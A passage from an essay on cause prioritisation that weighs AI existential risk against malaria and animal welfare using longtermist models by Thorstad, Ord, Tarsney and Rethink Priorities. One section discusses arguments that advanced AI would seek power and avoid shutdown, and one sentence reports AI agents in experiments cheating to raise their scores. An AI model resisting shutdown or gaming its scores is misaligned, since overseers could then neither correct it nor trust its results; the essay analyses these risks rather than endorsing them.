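AI ranks first, but its lead over animal welfare is far too small to trust. Lifland treats differences of one or two orders of magnitude as within the uncertainty of his estimates, and no difference in the table is larger than that. He concluded that strongly prioritising existential risks may require caring about future people. Someone who doesn't would have to be optimistic about how much effort helps, or give animals little weight, to prioritise these risks as strongly.

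The growth of the AI safety field has strengthened this conclusion. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide gives a rough upper figure of $1 billion a year for spending on alignment and control. At that level, doubling the spending costs ten times as much as Lifland assumed. If doubling still removes 1% of a 10% risk, the cost rises to $3,750 per life saved, a little more than GiveWell's current $3,000. A 20% risk would halve the cost. So for someone who counts only present lives, AI no longer has a clear advantage over malaria unless extra work removes more of the risk than 80,000 Hours estimated.

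One commenter on Lifland's post foresaw this problem. He expected tens of billions of dollars to reach the field and returns to fall by a factor of 10 to 100. He thought that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing all future generations together at 10 to 100 times the present one. That is a much weaker assumption than counting a million future generations equally with ours, since each future person would need only 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 of the weight of a living person.

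William MacAskill replied to Alexander that agreement between longtermists and everyone else is also fragile because people who care only about the present may decide that AI's benefits to them, including much longer lives, justify the risk. Judged by expected years of life, someone with 35 years left should accept a 10% chance of death from AI if success would add more than about four years. They would still want AI to be safer, but they would have much less reason to support delaying it, which is one of the main ways to reduce the risk, whereas a longtermist would consider even a century's delay a small loss.

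### Doubts about the forecast

The case without longtermism depends on the chance of catastrophe being fairly high, as the table comparing AI with malaria shows. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes one of the main reasons for thinking it is that high. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

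Thorstad considers two ways of closing the gap. The first is that developers will build AI with the wrong goals. He agrees that they will to some degree, since even a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but he sees little evidence for misalignment extreme enough to end human control. Most examples of badly chosen goals come from simple systems in games. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

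The second is a mathematical theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, under most ways of reassigning rewards among states of the world, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count different sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to go there and never leave. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that all the states are much alike, then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

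Thorstad's objection to the theorem is strong. His evidence about language models is weaker, because a model's answer to a question about a plan may not match what it does during a long task. The AI agents in the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues sometimes cheated to improve their scores, though this fell far short of trying to seize power. A forecast of 10% also doesn't require most intelligent agents to seize control, since a few among many could be enough. And his argument doesn't cover people who use AI to take power for themselves.

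He concludes that doubts about AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. How much more attractive depends on the reader's values. Suppose his paper persuades someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%. AI then loses 2 points of scale, which puts it slightly behind malaria for someone who gives future generations no weight. For a longtermist who counts a million generations fully, AI is still 800,000 times as big as malaria.

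Thorstad also lists ways to deny that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Creating more people may not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, and whatever replaces humanity might be wiser and more numerous. If these replies are right, the lost future is worth less, but the deaths of living people are as bad as before. A longtermist may consider disempowerment without mass death nearly as bad as extinction, while a person who counts only years of life lost may see little harm in it. The researchers' median of 5% combines extinction and disempowerment, so a person who counts only years of life lost should use only the part of it that involves people dying.

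### How values affect neglectedness

Values also affect neglectedness, under the rule that someone who cares X times as much about a problem as the average person has X times the impact by working on it. Suppose society spends $100 billion a year on health and $100 million on protecting future generations, because the average person values solving the second problem a thousandth as much. Suppose also that doubling either budget would solve the same share of its problem. By the average person's values, the next dollar does equal good in both places. But for someone who values solving the two problems equally, a dollar spent on future generations does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on health.

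On this person's score sheet, the two problems tie on scale and tractability, and future generations lead by 6 points on neglectedness. That entire lead comes from a difference in values, even though neglectedness is scored by spending. Neglectedness accounted for nearly all the variance in Todd's 2017 scores, but values could still have influenced them substantially by affecting what gets funded. Factory farming, for example, gets less than 1% of what the world spends on health, partly because most people give animals little weight.

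The scores in this example already include the multiplier X, because the person used their own values for scale and the real budgets for neglectedness. Multiplying by 1,000 again would count the same disagreement twice.

The rule works only if society's values explain the neglect. A field can also be small because people think its problem is unlikely, or impossible to solve. Someone who shares their values and beliefs gains nothing by moving there, and someone who rejects their beliefs has an advantage only if those beliefs are wrong. Neglect can also arise because governments fail to buy what their citizens already want. Shulman and Thornley calculate from Americans' willingness to pay for safety that the United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, some of the neglect of AI risk would remain even if everyone agreed about the future.

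### Letting readers change the values

The 2016 quiz let readers replace 80,000 Hours' assumptions with their own. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, the organisation's assumptions led to three of the ten problems being "recommended" (AI risk, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research) and the other seven, including health in poor countries, being only "sometimes recommended". The rubric still refers readers to an online tool for working through the most important judgement calls.

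A quiz like this can mislead people if its answers don't change the scores by the right amount. If a user says that future people don't matter, the quiz should subtract 12 points from AI if the scores count a million generations, but at most about 3 if they use the rubric's published rate and its percentages are absolute. In Todd's 2017 table, AI led health in poor countries by 7 points. If those scores used the published rate, AI would still have led by about 4 points for someone who gave future generations no weight, because its budget was so small. The field's growth since then has lowered its neglectedness score by 3.4 to 5.4 points, so with the other scores unchanged, AI and health in poor countries would now be roughly level for that person.

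## Whether vast differences in scale survive into cost-effectiveness

Cost-effectiveness depends on both how much is at stake in a problem and how much of it a dollar can secure. Scale measures only the first. Counting a million future generations makes AI risk about a million times bigger, and if people settle other star systems, the future could be 10³⁰ times as valuable as the present. This does not by itself mean that a dollar spent protecting that future does 10³⁰ times as much good as a dollar spent on people alive today.

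The small effect of each dollar on extinction risk can't cancel so large a difference in scale by itself. For $1 million, the best health programmes buy about 10,000 QALYs, or one 28-millionth of the 280 billion QALYs that people alive today have ahead of them. Benjamin Todd estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $1 million would lower it by one in 10 million. If surviving this century guaranteed a future 10³⁰ times as valuable as the present, spending on extinction risk would do nearly 3 × 10³⁰ times as much good as spending on health. Even if Todd was too optimistic by a factor of a million, the ratio would be above 10²⁴. Anyone who thinks the ratio is much smaller has to argue that health programmes also change the far future, that surviving this century secures only a little of the far future's value, or that the future may not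 be good.

### How big a gap longtermists believe in

In an online discussion of weaker forms of longtermism, one effective altruist said that many longtermists think the future is astronomically more valuable than the present, but almost none think that work on it is astronomically more cost-effective. Another participant tentatively believed both. They would prefer ten fairly able people devoting their careers to longtermist causes over 10,000 devoting theirs to other causes, if the 10,000 had no side effects on the long-term future. That implies longtermist work is at least 1,000 times as cost-effective. But the first speaker had meant something like 10³⁰ and didn't count 1,000 as astronomical, so the two hardly disagreed.

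The same discussion mentioned a survey in which leading effective altruists compared donations to different funds. By one account, most wouldn't say any fund did even 100 times as much good as another, and the highest answers were around 1,000. One respondent explained that their answer was low only because other causes help longtermist work, as GiveWell had done. They still thought work on the long-term future was astronomically better than work with no effect on it. So the survey is better evidence about how much people think causes help each other than about how they value the future.

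A gap of more than a million times between causes would have strange consequences for careers. Suppose someone's skills let them do as much for one cause as a donation of $100 million a year. If another cause were more than a million times better, they should take a minimum-wage job and give $100 a year to that cause. A gap of 1,000 times wouldn't require that, but it would still decide most career choices. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, so even a top performer would usually do more good in an ordinary job in the better cause.

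80,000 Hours gives two reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold gaps that its own scores imply. First, a very high score may be a mistake that nobody has noticed, so people should temper the scores with common sense, much as cluster thinking recommends. Second, the future is unpredictable, so work on a problem that doesn't seem pressing could turn out to be very useful.

Unexpected benefits from work on the rival problem limit the top problem's lead much more than the chance of a mistaken score does. If there is an even chance that the score is wrong and the top problem is no better than its rival, a 10,000-fold lead shrinks only to about 5,000-fold. But if the unexpected benefits are worth a hundredth as much as work on the top problem, the lead can't exceed 100-fold.

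### Side effects on the same future

The writer Brian Tomasik generalises this point. He argues that almost anything people do now may affect the whole future, including health programmes not designed to do so. He thinks some charities may be 5, 10 or perhaps 100 times as valuable as others, but is sceptical of claims that the difference is in the thousands. He considers a difference of 10³⁰ almost impossible, because the expected effect of ordinary charity on the far future would have to be almost exactly zero.

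An invented example shows how side effects can shrink the ratio. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year. Suppose that doubling it would change the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because wealth affects how well countries cooperate and how quickly they develop dangerous technology. Each extra dollar of output then changes the risk by one part in 10¹⁶. On Todd's estimate, a dollar spent on reducing extinction risk lowers it by one part in 10¹³. If a dollar spent on health adds a dollar to output, its effect on the future is 1,000 times smaller than that of a dollar spent on reducing extinction risk. This ratio doesn't depend on how large the future is, because both dollars affect the same future.

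This doesn't show whether the dollar spent on health helps or harms the future. Longtermists who suspect that economic growth is harmful on balance would have a reason to rank the health programme lower because of its side effect, and a ratio between a good and a bad effect means little. Others say they have no idea whether the side effects are good or bad. If the possible harms and benefits were equally large and likely, they would cancel out, and the gap could be as vast as before.

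Tomasik thinks such exact cancellation is implausible. He is probably right for people who have any evidence about how growth affects extinction risk, since that evidence is unlikely to balance perfectly. His argument is weaker for someone who has no evidence. Even if he is right, the gap narrows but the order stays the same, since in the example a dollar aimed at extinction risk still does 1,000 times as much for the future.

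### When catastrophes keep coming

Preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure the future if another could follow. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, worked out how much this matters, using a simple model by Toby Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

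v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The sum is four centuries (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) if the risk is 20% every century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody reduces the risk in this century alone by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, this one plus an expected four more, so a reduction of two percentage points is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2% per century, survival would be worth 50 centuries, but a tenth of the risk would be only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. On this model, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whatever the risk was.

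Thorstad's result weakens the usual argument for prioritizing a high risk of extinction, because someone who expects the risk to stay high must also expect a short future. If survival is worth five centuries instead of a million centuries, the scale of an existential risk falls by a factor of 200,000, or almost 11 points.

More optimistic versions of the model change this less than one might expect. If a century's value grows as the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and about 5 million centuries when it is 0.02%. If value instead stays constant, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth only five ninths of a century.

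### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. Ord and others believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which technology has made it powerful enough to destroy itself before it has learned to manage that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall and stay very low. Thorstad modelled this too. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century. The last row applies his formula to a lower risk than he considered.

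| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 16,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 0.5 |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% daily risk of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive, because a long life may follow, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

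Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now. Even compared with a country that had 5%, it would have only 20 times as many. He thinks that caring 20 times as much about extinction would not reduce the risk by nearly as much as the reply needs.

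Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is better. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people worried about extinction think it comes from technology, including some technology meant to make us safer. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also send one towards Earth. The result also depends on countries spending the ideal amount on safety, although each would prefer to leave the cost to others.

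*High risk, low reward* leaves out the reason for expecting the time of perils to end that is most relevant to AI risk, which is that advanced AI might help humanity, or a single powerful institution, manage every other danger. If so, work on AI safety could both lower this century's risk and help bring about the safe period. But the value of that work would then depend on a further forecast about what AI will do, which is at least as hard to check as the forecasts of catastrophe.

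Uncertainty about later risk favours longtermists more than Thorstad's examples suggest. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that even a small chance of near-zero risk can keep the expected value enormous. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century permanently, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 160 centuries in expectation, almost all of it from the 1% chance. The expected value is small only if one is extremely confident that humanity will never become safe.

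Even a steady extinction risk could be lower than the pessimists think. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that Nicholas Stern used an annual risk of 0.1%, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 10 more centuries at Stern's figure and about 100 at a tenth of it. Someone who found the two equally credible should expect about 55 centuries, equivalent to a steady risk of 1.8% per century. This is well below the average of the two risks, about 5% per century, because the lower estimate has much more influence on the expected number of centuries.

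### How long a difference lasts

A later extinction is only one way for an achievement to stop mattering. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually evolve here or arrive from elsewhere, and the universe would then contain a civilisation whether or not humans had survived. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, built a model that includes both possibilities. He compared $1 million spent on public health, worth about 10,000 QALYs, with $1 million spent on reducing existential risk. He counted only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now:

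expected benefit = p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here *p* is how much the money raises the chance that a civilisation exists in 1,000 years, and *V(t)* is the value per year that the civilisation produces *t* years after that. *r* is the expected number of events per year that would erase the difference, either by destroying the civilisation or by producing a replacement. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time *t*, so *r* works like a discount rate, although it doesn't reflect caring less about later people.

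In one version of the model, civilisation stays on Earth and produces 6 billion QALYs a year, roughly as many as it does now. In the other, it spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars reached grows with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in *r* can multiply the benefit by as much as 10,000. In the table, a figure above 1 means that existential risk work does more good than health spending.

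| Rate of erasing events | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million a year | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million a year | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles the stars, reducing existential risk does more good when *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly 1.3% per century. If not, *r* must be below about one in a million per century. Even when reducing existential risk does more good, the benefit may not last for billions of years. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly all the benefit comes within about the next million years.

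Tarsney chose a very pessimistic value for *p*. He assumed that if everyone on Earth worked only on improving the chance of survival for 1,000 years, they could raise it by at least one percentage point, and he assigned $1 million of spending a proportional share of that gain. The result is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a five-millionth of Todd's figure. If Todd's figure is right, existential risk work does more good than health spending even if civilisation stays on Earth and *r* is 1% a year. The Earth-bound column is therefore closer to a worst case than a best guess.

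Tarsney concluded that longtermism survives this challenge if people simply maximise expected value. He gave the optimistic assumptions small probabilities, such as one in 1,000 that civilisation will ever settle the stars and one in a million that each star will then support vast numbers of computer minds. Including these possibilities, along with small chances of faster travel and greater stability, made existential risk work more than 100 billion times as good as health spending. But the favourable assumptions had a joint probability of only 1 in 10¹⁴, and people who refuse to base decisions on such tiny probabilities can reasonably reject the conclusion.

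Long-lasting effects are also rarer for other kinds of work. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the probability of a large effect on the far future usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If each doubling in size made an effect ten times less likely, all the larger effects together would have only a quarter of the expected value of the smallest. He allows that surveys to find dangerous asteroids may be an exception. Tarsney also thinks that reducing existential risk may have longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later people can undo a reform or might have achieved it anyway. That would widen AI's lead over a campaign to change how people think about farmed animals, even if success in either would be equally good at first.

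### Whether a long future would be good

A long future is a reason to prevent extinction only if it would be better than no future. *Axiological Cluelessness (2025)* considers the possibility that nobody can predict whether the distant future will be good or bad. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, the future's expected value is zero, however many people it contains. Preventing extinction then matters mainly because it saves people alive now.

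The paper applies this to an estimate that $250 billion of health spending could cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. The original estimate counted 10¹⁶ future years of life lost in an extinction. If the far future has no expected value, the loss is only about 400 billion years of life (50 years for each of 8 billion people), and the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 25,000. Reducing the risk then costs more than $100 per year of life saved, which was GiveWell's figure for its top charities, under five of the six methods the paper uses to estimate the risk.

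However, only complete ignorance has this effect. Suppose the future will be either entirely good or entirely bad, and the chance that it is good is 50.1%. The good outcomes then outweigh the bad by 0.2% of 10¹⁶ years, or 20 trillion years, still 50 times the value of the years left to people now alive. In the paper's own calculation, 50.1% confidence in a good future is similarly enough to make most of the estimates better than GiveWell's. With fewer future people, the required confidence is higher.

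The case for complete ignorance relies on forecasters' poor records. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts for 20 years, found that their accuracy declined towards chance after five years, but Tarsney notes that in Tetlock's data it stayed significantly above chance. It is also easier to forecast whether people will on the whole want good lives for themselves than to forecast an election. A stronger reason for doubt is that the future may contain vast numbers of farmed animals, wild animals or digital minds, whose lives could be bad even if people's were good. Anyone who gives these beings little weight has less reason to worry, so the disagreement is partly about values.

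This doubt also applies less to AI risk than to other existential risks. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI catastrophe could leave a long-lasting civilisation run by AI. Improving that civilisation would be worthwhile even if it would have been better for nobody to exist. But this argument supports work on what powerful AI does with the future much more than work that only prevents extinction.

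### A model that combines these uncertainties

Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model lets people change many of these assumptions at once. It compares $1,000 spent on global health, animal welfare or existential risk, using a unit equivalent to a year of healthy human life. Users enter a range for each uncertain input. The model draws a value from every range, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times. For existential risk, it also randomly determines whether a catastrophe happens in the next few decades, and whether the project prevents it, makes no difference or causes it.

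By default, the model covers only 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. Users can extend the period and allow for humanity spreading through space. With a long future and inputs that Rethink Priorities considers plausible, existential risk work has a much higher expected value than anything else. The most promising animal welfare projects come well ahead of the leading health charities.

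But with a long future, the result for existential risk swings between positive and negative from one run of the program to the next, and settles down only after billions of simulations. If a project changes the outcome once in 10 million simulations, most sets of 150,000 will contain no case in which it matters, and the few that do will give an enormous figure. One commenter asked why Rethink Priorities used random draws when it might be able to calculate the answer exactly. An exact calculation would remove the swings, but the answer would still depend on the same rare outcomes.

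The existential risk results depended most on forecasts of how long our descendants survive and how fast they spread through space. The value of an individual life, which sounds more like a moral question, made little difference. Rethink Priorities warns that the model treats its inputs as unrelated, and that relationships between them could reverse the result. For instance, if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands fastest, existential risk work could be extremely harmful in expectation. The model also leaves out many kinds of longtermist work and can't account for mistakes in its own structure.

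A newer version, which Rethink Priorities uses to divide the money in its Cross-Cause Fund, makes value assumptions more visible. The model estimates each charity fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years from now, and users decide how much each period counts. When a commenter asked about the last period, a staff member replied that any weight meaningfully above zero gives work on catastrophic risks a very large score. Suppose a project does one unit of good within 500 years and a million units later. It scores 1 if the later period counts for nothing and 1,001 if it counts for 0.1%. Rethink Priorities prevents the last period from deciding the whole budget by dividing its confidence among 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight.

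The new model also uses eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to views that discount optimistic scenarios or give extra weight to avoiding harm. These can matter more than the size of the future. For example, a project might have a two-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. Its expected value is excellent if the future is large enough. But someone who counts harms twice as heavily as benefits would see no value in it, and someone who counts them three times as heavily would oppose it, more strongly the larger the future is.

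Uncertainty is a more technical reason to give distant effects less weight. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* estimates how uncertainty grows with time and shows how a person who starts out sceptical might trust estimates less the further ahead they reach. Trusting them less is a judgement about evidence, whereas a weight of zero on people after 2526 is usually a judgement about value. A user can enter the same number for either reason, so nobody can tell from the final budget which judgement produced it.

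### AI against malaria at different levels of later risk

Thorstad's formula shows how much the comparison between AI and malaria depends on what happens after this century. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, the field spends $1 billion a year, and doubling that spending for 30 years would remove 1% of the risk, as 80,000 Hours estimated. Each extra $1 million then lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 30 million. The table compares this with spending $1 million on health, which gains 10,000 QALYs, and also shows the results if doubling the spending removes 0.1% or 10% of the risk. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth, produces 6 billion QALYs a year, and gets no long-term benefit from the health spending.

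| Later risk per century | AI against health if doubling removes 0.1% | If doubling removes 1% | If doubling removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 20 times | 200 times | 2,000 times |
| 0.1% | 200 times | 2,000 times | 20,000 times |
| One in a million | 200,000 times | 2 million times | 20 million times |

The result changes by a factor of 100 across the columns, which cover the whole range that Kwa thought realistic for tractability, and by a factor of 200,000 down the rows. So persistence, which is a question of fact, is the more important uncertainty in this comparison. But tractability matters much more when the later risk is high. With a 20% risk in every century, AI leads by only 2 points on the middle estimate, which 80,000 Hours would consider close, and a tenfold fall in tractability would erase the lead. With a one-in-a-million risk, AI leads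 by more than 12 points, and no realistic estimate of tractability could change the order.

Scale therefore still dominates after these corrections if humanity has a good chance of becoming very safe, but its dominance mostly disappears if humanity doesn't. People who are unsure must also decide how to treat the small chance of a very long future. Someone who gives the last row a 1% chance and the first row 99% would still put AI about 20,000 times ahead of malaria by expected value. Someone with the same forecasts and the same values about future people, but who ignores chances that small, would put AI 10 times ahead.

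Persistence has no such effect on the choice between AI and engineered pandemics, because higher risk later on reduces the value of preventing either by the same proportion.
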